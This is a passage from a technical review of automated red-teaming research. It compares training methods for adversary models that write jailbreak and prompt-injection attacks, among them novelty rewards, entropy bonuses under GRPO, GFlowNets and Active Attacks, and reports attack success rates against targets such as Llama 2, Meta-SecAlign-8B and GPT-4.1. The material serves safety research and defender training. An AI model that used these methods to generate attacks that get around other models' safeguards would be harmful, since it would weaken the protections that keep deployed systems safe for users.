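The next table compares the methods over three runs each. The last two columns measure variety among the successful prompts, and higher values mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains, scaled here so that it doesn't exceed 1.

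| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording, from Self-BLEU | Vendi score for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack reward and KL penalty only | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues, default weights | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| *DiveR-CT*, high threshold | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.110 |
| Hong and colleagues, lower attack weight | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| *DiveR-CT*, medium threshold, all earlier prompts | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.117 |
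| *DiveR-CT*, medium threshold, 16 nearest prompts | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.123 |

The first row shows almost complete collapse. Novelty rewards prevent this while keeping the success rate nearly the same, and *DiveR-CT* produces more variety than the older method at each level of success.

The lower half of the table suggests that the nearest-neighbour reward explains only part of the gain in diversity. When *DiveR-CT* compares new prompts with all earlier ones, it already reaches a Vendi score of 0.117, against 0.084 for Hong and colleagues' method at the same success rate. Switching to the 16 nearest prompts adds only 0.006, which is smaller than the reported variation between runs. The switch seems to matter more without the threshold. When Zhao and colleagues added it to Hong and colleagues' method, the Vendi score rose from 0.083 (at a success rate of 0.444) to 0.102 (at 0.481).

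Average similarity is also a weak measure of variety and may hide some differences between collections. If a collection contains k unrelated prompts in equal shares, the average similarity of two randomly drawn prompts is 1/k. Going from one prompt to two lowers it by 0.5, but going from ten to 100 lowers it by only 0.09. At the high threshold, the score based on average distance in meaning was 0.378 for *DiveR-CT* and 0.360 for the older method, a much smaller relative gap than between their Vendi scores.

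Zhao and colleagues argue that the threshold helps because a tester has little reason to prefer an unsafe score of 0.96 to one of 0.83. However, their threshold applies to the average score, so a prompt scoring 0.96 still contributes more than one scoring 0.83 while the adversary is below the threshold. In an idealised setting with fixed novelty rewards, the best adversary under such a threshold would also be the best one for some fixed weight on the attack reward. The advantage over Hong and colleagues' method therefore probably comes from changing the weight during training, since the weight can fall when the adversary is well above the threshold and let it explore more.

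The adjustable weight also helps against stronger targets. When Zhao and colleagues attacked the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), the success rate of Hong and colleagues' method fell sharply at its default weights. A strong target makes the attack reward harder to earn but not the novelty bonus, so fixed weights shift the adversary towards prompts that are new but harmless. *DiveR-CT* can respond by raising the weight on the attack reward.

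Two further tests suggest that the added variety is useful. The adversary trained only on attack reward and a KL penalty had a much lower success rate when a second classifier, not used in training, scored its results. An adversary that relies on one prompt is especially vulnerable to this, because a single mistake by the first classifier can account for most of its apparent success.

In the other test, Zhao and colleagues paired successful prompts with refusals, mixed these pairs with ordinary instructions and trained the target on the mixture. Prompts from *DiveR-CT* made the target most resistant to attacks from three separate test sets, and prompts from Hong and colleagues' method came second. The target's general abilities stayed about the same.

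### Variety when the defender also learns

Zheng and colleagues test the value of variety more directly by training the defender alongside the adversary. Both models start from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The adversary rewrites harmful prompts from a dataset to make them more effective. Its diversity reward averages a word-overlap score and an embedding score, and has a weight of 5.

The next table gives results on prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. Zheng and colleagues measured attack success on three other models and averaged the results.

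| Training of the adversary | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, no diversity reward | 37.72% | 0.52 |
| Fixed target, diversity reward | 33.60% | 0.88 |
| Learning defender, no diversity reward | 45.06% | 0.52 |
| Learning defender, diversity reward | 48.57% | 0.70 |

On this dataset, the learning defender made the adversary more effective but no more varied. This is compatible with the game analysis, in which a defender that can treat prompts separately gives the adversary no reason to use several. Results were more mixed on the other two datasets, where, without a diversity reward, training against a learning defender raised diversity from 0.40 to 0.47 and from 0.49 to 0.66.

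The diversity reward lowered attack success when the target was fixed but raised it when the defender learned. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the fixed target was too easy to attack, so the adversary didn't learn to write prompts that were both varied and effective.

The defender benefited more clearly. On the Anthropic dataset, attacks succeeded 10.89% of the time against a defender trained without a learning adversary. Adding the adversary reduced this to 9.27%, and rewarding the adversary for diversity reduced it to 4.54%. The diversity reward also lowered attack success on the other two datasets, from 7.81% to 3.44% and from 21.88% to 14.37%. Most of the improvement came from the diversity reward rather than from alternating between the two models. A moderate weight on the reward worked best for the defender.

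The defender results are stronger evidence than the adversary's diversity scores. Zheng and colleagues measure diversity with the same kinds of comparison they use in the reward, so a higher score partly shows that the adversary learned what it was trained to do. They test the defender on separate collections of prompts. The tables give single values without error bars, but the improvement appears on all three datasets and on a fourth set of more elaborate attacks, where the attack success rate fell from 15.36% to 10.42%.

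In the appendix examples, the adversary trained without the diversity reward answered two unrelated inputs with nearly the same question, while the one trained with it wrote prompts close to the subject of each input. Two examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that some of the variety came from the adversary using its inputs again. That dependence on the input adds to total entropy, but an entropy bonus computed for a given input doesn't count it.

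### The untested bonus

Zheng and colleagues use the cross-entropy bonus only in their theory. The rise in diversity from 0.52 to 0.70 therefore supports a reward with a long memory and a measure of similarity, not a bonus based on the previous round's probabilities.

The theory predicts that the adversary will jump between narrow sets of prompts from round to round when refreshes are rare and the KL penalty is weak. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could store the adversary's parameters at the start of each round, use them to calculate the novelty bonus, and vary the KL weight and the number of steps between refreshes. They would have to measure each round's adversary separately to detect the jumps.

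## Experiments with entropy bonuses in trained prompt generators

Hong and colleagues found that an entropy bonus alone helped their adversary only slightly, but they probably gave it too little weight to matter. Two sets of experiments from 2026 gave the bonus a larger role. One suggests that whether an adversary finds any effective prompts can depend on the bonus, and the other suggests that the bonus adds little to the variety of ideas in those prompts. Both used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that tends to reduce the adversary's entropy.

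### How GRPO narrows an adversary

GRPO judges each prompt against others written for the same task, so it doesn't need a separate model to predict rewards. Training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary writes a group of prompts for one task.
2. The target answers each prompt, and a judge scores the answers.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each prompt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the prompt's advantage.
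4. The algorithm makes the tokens of prompts with positive advantages more likely and those of prompts with negative advantages less likely. A rule called clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set amount in one update.

Most versions also include a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model.

Suppose a group contains 15 prompts, and each earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If only one prompt succeeds, its advantage is 3.74 and each of the others gets −0.27. If none succeeds, every advantage is zero and the adversary learns nothing from the group. Against a target that resists 99% of prompts, about 86% of groups contain no success.

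*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes this collapse in an adversary trained to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text, such as a web page, that the target reads while doing something else. When successes are rare, the adversary learns the patterns of the few prompts that worked. Its prompts become more alike, so it is less likely to find a different approach. Once the prompts in a group are nearly identical, they tend to earn identical rewards, and training stalls.

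*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of entropy to individual tokens. If a sampled token has a positive advantage, GRPO raises its probability and lowers the probability of every alternative. A negative advantage does the opposite. The model samples likely tokens most often, so positive advantages mostly make likely tokens even more likely, which reduces entropy.

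Jin and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The average entropy per token ended at 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Positive advantages don't always reduce entropy, though, because making a rare token more likely can increase it. When they loosened the clipping limit on probability increases, which mainly restricts rare tokens, the final entropy was 0.54.

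GRPO gives every attempt in a group an advantage of zero when none succeeds. A long run of failures therefore doesn't restore the adversary's entropy by making its usual wording less likely, even though this is when more varied prompts would be most useful.

A narrow set of training tasks makes entropy collapse worse. In runs with one update per batch, Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 after training on about 17,000 problems and less than 0.03 after training on about 600. Yin and colleagues train their adversary on only 100 examples.

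### The pull hidden in a KL penalty

A KL penalty might seem to solve the problem already. By the KL identity, a penalty with weight η towards a reference model p is

−η · KL(q, p) = η · H(q) − η · H(q, p)

The term η · H(q) is an entropy bonus, and the term −η · H(q, p) penalises prompts that have low probability under the reference model. Yin and colleagues keep the entropy bonus but drop the penalty, because their reference is a general-purpose model with no information about effective attacks, and an adversary has to move far from such a model to succeed.

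The term they drop is a cross-entropy bonus with its sign reversed, measured against a fixed model instead of the previous round's adversary. A cross-entropy bonus of weight η against that fixed model would cancel it exactly.

This argument explains slow discovery better than it explains collapse. In theory, a KL penalty towards a fixed model keeps some probability on every prompt that model can write. If entropy collapses anyway, the penalty may be too weak, or training may be far from its optimum. Dropping the pull towards ordinary language also has a drawback, because only the attack reward then favours readable prompts, and that reward is almost always zero early in training.

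Yin and colleagues expect a plain entropy bonus to dominate the weak reward signal, flatten the next-token probabilities and fill the prompts with random words.

### A bonus that depends on entropy and reward

Their solution is to apply the bonus only when the adversary's entropy falls below 0.5. If this is an average per token, it corresponds to about 1.65 equally likely choices for each one. The weight also depends on r, the average reward in the current batch:

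γ(r) = 0.001 + 0.009 · (0.5 − r) / 0.5 for r below 0.5

The entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01 when no prompt succeeds, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed, and 0.001 when half or more do. The threshold works like the one in Bose and colleagues' regulariser, which stops rewarding entropy once there is enough of it.

In the theory, the weight on entropy determines how widely the final distribution spreads. Yin and colleagues reduce this weight by a factor of ten as the adversary improves, because they want the adversary to concentrate on effective prompts once it has found them. Their bonus is meant to help the search, so a narrow final adversary would not be a failure.

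They also multiply the advantages of successful prompts by up to five when successes are rare, arguing that the many failures would otherwise outweigh the few successes. In the example with one success among 15 prompts, the multiplier is about 4.5. But in GRPO, the positive and negative advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the one success already has as much total weight as the 14 failures. The multiplier gives the success more weight than all the failures combined. Judging by Jin and colleagues' results, it should also make entropy fall faster.

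### Finding effective prompts with and without the bonus

In the main experiment, an adversary with 4 billion parameters attacks Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over 13 sets of test tasks.

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.05 |
| Larger advantages for successes, no entropy bonus | 0.09 |
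| Entropy bonus, ordinary advantages | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.87 |

The larger advantages add 0.30 when the entropy bonus is present but help little without it, as expected if they speed up the loss of entropy. The clearest evidence for the bonus is the difference between 0.09 without it and 0.87 with it. Comparisons with the top row are harder to interpret because ordinary GRPO also kept the KL penalty, which the full method drops.

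Yin and colleagues give single values without error bars. Ordinary variation between runs seems unlikely to explain a difference of 0.78, but the variation could be large here. Whether an adversary finds its first few successes before its entropy collapses is partly luck, so two runs could end very differently.

The paper doesn't measure how varied the prompts are, but it gives indirect evidence by reporting how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. For ordinary GRPO this rate is 13%. Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance each would succeed at least once about 40% of the time, so the real attempts tended to succeed or fail together. Repetitive prompts would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks. For the full method the rate is 100%, which could come from either varied prompts or near-copies of one reliable prompt.

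The experiment supports the theory's claim that rewarding entropy can stop an adversary from settling too early, but it doesn't test whether the bonus leaves the adversary with a variety of effective prompts.

### A trial that measured variety

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, from Microsoft, adapts Yin and colleagues' entropy bonus to an adversary with 14 billion parameters that attacks GPT-4.1. The bonus applies while average entropy is below 2.0 and covers only the first five tokens of each prompt, where the researchers expect the adversary to commit to a strategy. Its weight is 0.01 when the average reward is at least 0.8 and rises towards a maximum as the reward falls.

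Entropy stayed moderate with a maximum weight of 0.1, but with 0.15 it rose out of control and the prompts became incoherent. Incoherent prompts get low rewards, and low rewards increase the weight, so this feedback may have contributed. The threshold evidently didn't keep the prompts readable, although it should have countered the rise by switching the bonus off.

The paper also tests on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which adds no bonus. OPEFO estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It then strengthens one group of updates and weakens the other, so that their effects on entropy roughly cancel in each batch.

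The researchers trained three adversaries for 200 steps each and had them write eight prompts for every request in a test set.

| Measure | No entropy control | Entropy bonus, maximum weight 0.1 | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied wording) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

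The entropy bonus changed every measure in the direction the theory predicts. Entropy and variety rose, and attack success fell by about ten percentage points. The gain in variety of meaning was small, but all eight prompts target the same request, which limits how different they can be. The paper doesn't report how many runs each column is based on, and its main co-training results come from one run per setting, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be noise.

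When the researchers read samples of the prompts, they found less variety than the scores suggest. Both without entropy control and with OPEFO, the adversary almost always presented its request in the same kind of setting and changed only the phrasing. With the entropy bonus, it used more settings, but the researchers judged the underlying approach to be the same.

Token-level entropy may not have fallen much in this comparison. The run with OPEFO began at an entropy of 0.89, and the adversary without any control ended at 1.02. If all three runs started from the same model and both values were measured in the same way, the uncontrolled adversary ended with more entropy per token than it started with. OPEFO's corrections also stayed small throughout, which the paper takes as a sign that there was little imbalance to correct. But elsewhere the paper describes entropy as falling steadily without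 regularisation, so the two values may have been measured differently.

The narrow choice of strategy has another possible cause, which the paper doesn't discuss. The adversary also earns a reward for the quality of its prompt, weighted half as much as the attack reward, and part of it depends on following the strategy in its instructions. An adversary that found a different strategy could lose some of this reward, so an entropy bonus has to outweigh an incentive to keep to one strategy. The researchers suggest giving the adversary several sets of instructions or rewarding new strategies directly, but they tested neither.

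They also suspect that the lack of variety left gaps in the defender's training. Training a defender alongside a 14-billion-parameter adversary reduced the attack success rate from 18.8% to 4.7% on one standard test, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreak prompts in other styles.

### Many wordings of one idea

An average entropy of 1.02 per token is well above the zero entropy of a point mass. It is equivalent to choosing each token from about 2.8 equally likely options, and a 50-token prompt would have a total entropy of about 51. By the theory's measure, the uncontrolled adversary had not collapsed, although a tester would have learned little from reading more of its prompts.

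The entropy over whole prompts can be split by idea:

H(prompt) = H(idea) + average of H(wording, given the idea)

A tester cares mostly about H(idea), but an entropy bonus pays equally for both parts.

Two hypothetical adversaries write prompts of 40 tokens. Adversary 1 always expresses the same idea, but at 20 places in the prompt it chooses evenly between two synonyms. It can produce about a million different prompts, and its total entropy is 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. Adversary 2 chooses evenly among 50 ideas and always words each one the same way, so its total entropy is ln 50, or 3.9.

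| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 1 | 50 |
| Number of different prompts | 1,048,576 | 50 |
| Entropy over whole prompts | 13.9 | 3.9 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Entropy over ideas | 0 | 3.9 |

Any entropy bonus based on tokens or whole prompts favours adversary 1. Six more synonyms would give adversary 1 a larger bonus than adversary 2 gets from 50 ideas. Synonyms are also easier to learn, because swapping one word rarely affects the attack reward, while a new idea usually fails until the adversary has learned to use it.

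*Learning to Attack and Defend* blames the result partly on controlling entropy at the level of tokens. But the exact entropy bonus from the theory would have the same weakness. Suppose an idea has N wordings that all earn the attack reward a. Adding up their probabilities in the softmax solution gives

probability of the idea ∝ N · exp(a/γ)

If two ideas work equally well, but one can be worded in 2^20 ways and the other in 2^10, the adversary uses the second idea in only about one of every thousand prompts. The distribution is as spread out over prompts as the attack reward allows, but almost all of the prompts express the first idea.

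In this case a token-level bonus could do better. The bonus in *Learning to Attack and Defend* depends on the adversary's uncertainty at each position, and doesn't reward a token for leading to more possible continuations. If the opening token alone decided between the two ideas, the bonus would favour choosing each half the time, regardless of how many wordings followed. Restricting the bonus to the first five tokens is therefore a sensible attempt to use token-level entropy to vary the adversary's strategy. However, the adversary can begin a prompt in many ways without changing what it does next.

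### A narrow range of useful weights

The entropy bonus worked at a maximum weight of 0.1 and failed at 0.15. Jin and colleagues found a similarly narrow range on mathematics problems, although their weights are on a different scale. Without a bonus, entropy collapsed. A weight of 0.001 reduced the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy rise continuously later in training. A weight of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the collapse worse.

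Entropy rose with each increase in the weight, which is good evidence for the direction of the effect. Jin and colleagues also measured the variety of the model's answers by the share of distinct word sequences. Within each run, variety rose and fell with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Like Self-BLEU, this measures wording, so it can't show whether the model also found more ways to solve a problem.

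The softmax solution changes smoothly with γ, so it doesn't explain a sudden failure between two nearby values of γ. One possible cause is the build-up of unsuitable tokens that Huang and colleagues describe. Another is that training changes the balance between the bonus and the reward. As more prompts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages shrink towards zero, but a fixed entropy bonus keeps pushing the generator towards higher entropy.

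Adjusting the weight to reach a target entropy avoids some of this sensitivity. Jin and colleagues tested a rule that raises the weight slightly after each step where entropy is below the target and lowers it after each step where it isn't. The bonus applies only when entropy is below the target. With a target of 0.2, training ended at an entropy of 0.197. This rule adjusts the weight based on entropy, whereas Yin and colleagues adjust it based on reward. Reward can be low because the adversary is stuck, in which case more entropy helps, or because its prompts are already too random, in which case more entropy does harm.

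Keeping entropy up did not reduce accuracy in these runs. With a target near the model's starting entropy, average accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO with the same number of updates per batch. These are single values, so the difference means little, but there was no drop like the ten-point loss in the red-teaming trial.

### When more entropy helps

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest that such differences arise because an entropy bonus helps on tasks with many correct solutions and hurts on tasks with few. For four kinds of problem, they measured the average number of distinct correct solutions and how an entropy bonus changed the chance that at least one of eight attempts would be correct.

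| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern agrees with Shen's synthetic test, in which a bonus helped only when several actions were optimal. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differ in much more than their number of solutions. But if the explanation is right, a bonus should help in red teaming, because most targets have many prompts they answer badly.

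The ten-point loss doesn't necessarily contradict this. An adversary that varies its attempts more may succeed less often per attempt and still find a weakness in more cases. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports only one success rate, apparently averaged over all attempts. With eight prompts per request, it could also have reported how many requests had at least one successful prompt. That would show whether the extra variety made up for the lower success rate.

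Gai and colleagues use the term "entropy bonus" for two different rewards. The experiments in the table use the entropy of the current model. Their theory instead rewards outputs that the starting model p finds unlikely and adds a KL penalty towards p. In the terms used here, this is a cross-entropy bonus against a fixed model. With bonus weight γ and penalty weight η, the best distribution is the one derived earlier for a single round, with p in place of the previous distribution:

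q(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 − γ/η) · exp(a(x)/η)

The paper's own method, differential smoothing, gives the novelty bonus only to correct answers. For incorrect answers it reverses the sign, so an unusual mistake earns less than a common one. In practice, the probabilities come from the version of the model that wrote the current batch, so this is close to a test of the cross-entropy bonus on a language model. The method refreshes these probabilities with every batch and clips large changes, so in theory the bonus should act much like an entropy bonus on the correct answers, without large jumps between rounds.

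The results fit that prediction. On Countdown, differential smoothing raised the success rate by about 4% over ordinary GRPO, regardless of how many attempts were allowed. On mathematics problems, it raised the chance of solving a problem in 64 attempts by between 0.5% and 6.7%. The benefit also appeared at very large numbers of attempts, where a model needs variety to keep finding new solutions. With 8,192 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO left the model 3.8 percentage points worse than before training, while differential smoothing left it 1.6 points better.

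Restricting the bonus to successes could be even more useful for an adversary, because it removes the reward for noise. Suppose p gives a useless prompt a probability of e^−40, and γ is half of η. The ordinary cross-entropy bonus raises the prompt's weight in the formula above to e^−20, about 500 million times as much. If only successful prompts earn the bonus, its weight stays at e^−40. The proportions among successful prompts are the same in both cases, so removing the bonus from failures doesn't reduce the variety a tester would want.

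Gai and colleagues tested their method on problems with checkable answers. An adversary instead has to rely on a classifier or another model to judge success, and could earn the bonus by finding unusual ways to fool that judge. It could also earn the bonus by rewording one effective idea.

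## Experiments that change the objective: sampling in proportion to reward, and rewarding spread within a batch

The methods tested so far add a bonus to the average attack reward, because maximising that average alone favours a single prompt. Some researchers have replaced the objective. One approach is to specify how often the adversary should write each prompt and train it to match those frequencies. Another is to lower the reward for an idea as it becomes more common in the current batch. The second approach can stop an adversary from earning its bonus by rewording one idea, provided that someone has defined what counts as a different idea.

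### Matching a distribution

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object with a probability proportional to its reward, R(x). For an adversary, the steps are tokens and the object is a prompt. The reward usually combines the attack reward with the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model p, which keeps the text natural:

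R(x) = p(x) · exp(a(x)/η)

The desired distribution is then q*(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R over all prompts. This is the softmax solution derived earlier for a KL penalty of weight η towards p, and with a uniform p it is the solution for an entropy bonus. So the target distribution of a GFlowNet is no more varied than that of entropy regularisation. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which brought GFlowNets to red teaming, acknowledges the equivalence in a footnote.

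The difference is in how the adversary learns. GFlowNet training minimises the trajectory balance loss,

[log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

which is zero for every prompt only when q equals q*. Nobody can compute Z, so the algorithm learns an estimate of it along with q.

If all the training prompts come from the current adversary, the average gradient of this loss is twice the gradient of KL(q, q*), so it matches the gradient of the entropy objective up to a constant factor. But the loss also works on prompts stored from earlier in training. Suppose a stored prompt should have a probability of 0.01, but the adversary now writes it one time in a million. The expression in brackets is then −9.2, so replaying the prompt pushes its probability up strongly. The prompt would have had almost no effect with the weights that Bose and colleagues needed to reuse such examples.

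### First results in red teaming

Lee and colleagues use the logarithm of the classifier's score as the attack reward and divide it by a temperature, β. If the target gives only one answer, this is equivalent to raising the score to the power 1/β. A prompt that scores 0.9 should then be 1.8 times as common as one that scores 0.5 at β = 1, about 360 times as common at β = 0.1, and about 10^25 times as common at β = 0.01. When they tried values of β across this range, the GFlowNet produced either diverse prompts that mostly failed or effective prompts with little diversity.

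The language model's probability is just as hard to balance. Three example prompts all drew toxic replies with near certainty, but differences in this term made one of them more than 10^24 times as likely as either of the others.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected prompts from the whole first stage, kept those that passed thresholds for toxicity and fluency, and trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. The final adversary is thus closer to the mixture of all past rounds discussed earlier than to the distribution at the end of the first stage.

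The next table shows how often prompts drew toxic replies after training against Gemma 2B, averaged over five runs. The other two models were not used in training.

| Training of the adversary | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack reward and KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 66.6% |

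The adversary in the first row wrote almost identical prompts. Lee and colleagues tried these prompts on ten other models, and they worked on one and failed completely on the other nine.

In a separate run against Llama 2, the adversary trained with novelty rewards failed in the opposite way. Its prompts differed more in meaning than the GFlowNet's, but none of them worked. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with strong targets. Different reward weights might have narrowed the gap.

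The imitation stage raised the GFlowNet's success rate against Gemma from 11.6% to 85.2%, but this stage needs good prompts to imitate. Against Llama 2, GFlowNet training produced 9,021 such prompts, while the novelty method produced none.

### Why a GFlowNet can stay narrow, and how retraining the target helps

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that GFlowNet adversaries still concentrated on a few kinds of harm. One reason is that replaying stored prompts can bring back a kind of prompt the adversary has stopped producing, but can't introduce one it has never sampled.

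The desired distribution can itself also be narrow, because equally effective ideas keep the proportions they had under the language model. If that model writes idea A in 1% of its prompts and idea B in 0.01%, and both have an attack reward of 1, even a perfectly trained GFlowNet will use A a hundred times as often as B.

Active Attacks changes the rewards by retraining the target at regular intervals:

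1. The researchers fine-tune the target to refuse all the successful prompts collected so far.
2. They reset the adversary to its starting model and empty its store of prompts.
3. The new adversary trains against the updated target.

By default this takes five rounds, after which a final adversary learns to imitate the successful prompts from all of them.

In the example, once the target refuses A, A's attack reward falls from 1 to 0. At η = 0.1 this cuts A's weight by a factor of about 22,000, so B goes from a hundredth as common as A to 220 times as common. The collection keeps growing, so the target is still trained to refuse A, and the adversary would gain little reward by returning to it. Resetting the adversary also avoids having to restore diversity to a collapsed model, which an entropy bonus does badly.

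To measure the effect, Yun and colleagues introduce a score called categorical distance. A classifier assigns each prompt to one of a fixed set of harm categories, and the distance between two prompts is 0 if their categories match and 1 if they don't. If a share c_k of the prompts belongs to category k, the average distance between two randomly drawn prompts is

1 − Σ c_k²

Rewording a prompt within its category doesn't change this score. The novelty and GFlowNet adversaries did fairly well on average distance in meaning but poorly on categorical distance, while Active Attacks did well on both.

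Yun and colleagues then trained targets to refuse each method's prompts and attacked them with prompts from all the methods. Averaged over four models, targets trained on the novelty method's prompts resisted 82.9% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary GFlowNet and 99.7% for Active Attacks. All three adversaries had queried the target equally often.

In a direct comparison, 31.28% of the prompts from Active Attacks succeeded against a target trained on GFlowNet prompts, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet prompts succeeded against a target trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper presents the ratio of these rates as an improvement of more than 400 times. But 0.07% is less than one prompt in 1,024, so one more success would change the ratio enormously, and the 31.28% rate is more informative.

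Retraining the target added only 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. It also strengthened adversaries trained by two other methods, one of which used novelty rewards, so the benefit doesn't depend on a GFlowNet.

A target that refuses everything would have a defence rate of 100%. Yun and colleagues report that scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, but those benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

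### Removing the unknown constant

*Stable-GFlowNet* attributes much of the instability of GFlowNet training to the estimate of Z. Suppose the adversary already matches the desired distribution, but the estimate of log Z is too low by 2. The expression in the loss is then −2 for every prompt. The resulting updates cancel on average for freshly sampled prompts, adding only noise, but they don't cancel for stored prompts, so training makes those prompts more likely and all others less likely until the estimate is corrected.

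The paper's solution is to compare prompts in pairs. With f(x) = log q(x) − log R(x), the loss for prompts x and y is

[f(x) − f(y)]²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. Averaged over pairs from the current adversary, the loss is twice the variance of f. It is zero when f has the same value for every prompt, which is the condition suggested earlier for telling a settled adversary from a stuck one.

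When the adversary supplies its own samples, this loss is close to zero both at the optimum and after a collapse. Suppose two prompts have equal rewards. If the adversary writes one 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average loss is 0.87. If it writes the second only once in a million prompts, the average loss falls to 0.0004, because the two are almost never sampled together. Replaying stored high-reward prompts keeps such pairs in training.

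*Stable-GFlowNet* also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since random variation in the target's answers could explain the difference. It stops multiplying the reward by the language model's probability, and instead gives zero reward to any prompt whose least likely tokens fall below a fluency cutoff.

The next table gives averages over three runs of 1,024 prompts each. "Distinct attacks" counts groups of successful prompts with similar meanings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

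| Method | Attack success rate | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| *Stable-GFlowNet* | 92.6% | 134 |

The ordinary GFlowNet produced about 54 successful prompts for each distinct attack, so it had largely collapsed too. The main comparison doesn't include Active Attacks.

The fluency rule seems to matter more than the new loss. With the original loss, replacing the language-model probability with the cutoff raised the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121. Without a language constraint, training with either loss found no successful attacks, because the classifier scored meaningless text at 0.2 to 0.3. The paper calls this a local optimum, but as with a large entropy bonus, meaningless strings would dominate even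 the exact solution if probability is simply proportional to the score, as in the paper's main formula. A perfect attack would be only about four times as likely as a meaningless string that scores 0.25.

Some instability remains. On Llama 3.2 3B, prompts from *Stable-GFlowNet* succeeded 15.0 ± 17.4% of the time, and those from the ordinary GFlowNet succeeded 32.2 ± 32.1% of the time.

### Distribution matching on reasoning problems

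Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, apply distribution matching to hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They attribute collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximising the entropy objective minimises KL(q, q*), which averages over the model's output, so a good answer the model never writes has little effect. The opposite divergence, KL(q*, q), becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything q* includes.

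The direction of the divergence matters when the model can't represent q* or training stops before reaching it. Direction can't fully explain collapse, because both divergences are zero only when q equals q*, and q* is a point mass if there is no entropy term and one answer is best.

The paper's method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), works on each group of answers that GRPO samples. It computes a softmax of the rewards, with temperature α, and a softmax of the model's average log-probability per token. It then adds the squared difference between the two to the GRPO loss.

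The paper concludes that a perfect match would make each answer's probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is its reward. That would be true for total log-probabilities, but averaging over tokens changes the result. If answers x and y both have L tokens, a perfect match requires

log q(x) − log q(y) = L · (r(x) − r(y)) / α

so the real temperature is α/L. With α = 1 and answers of 400 tokens, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer e^40 times as likely. Equally good answers of the same length keep equal probabilities, but slightly worse ones all but disappear. This may be why DMPO ended with lower entropy than GRPO while achieving better scores.

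On text problems, DMPO's answers averaged 43.9% of the quality of a heuristic solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On image problems, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. The matching loss alone scored only 38.5% on the image problems, so the gain came from combining it with GRPO. FlowRL, which adapts GFlowNets to reasoning, scored 38.9%. The tests measure the validity and quality of answers, but not how many different answers a model finds. The results suggest that distribution matching can improve a search, but they are weaker evidence about whether it produces variety.

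### Dividing the reward by an outcome's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, measure variety more directly, on problems with a known list of acceptable answers. They start with a model that chooses directly among outcomes. As it trains on average reward, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

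p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

where A is an outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose i and j have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, both earn 0.9, and all other outcomes earn nothing. The average reward is 0.72, so A is 0.18 for both. The two products are 0.090 and 0.054, and i pulls ahead although j is just as good.

Collapse is inevitable only while the objective remains average reward, and an entropy bonus changes that objective. Sinha and colleagues, however, describe collapse as inevitable regardless of entropy regularisation.

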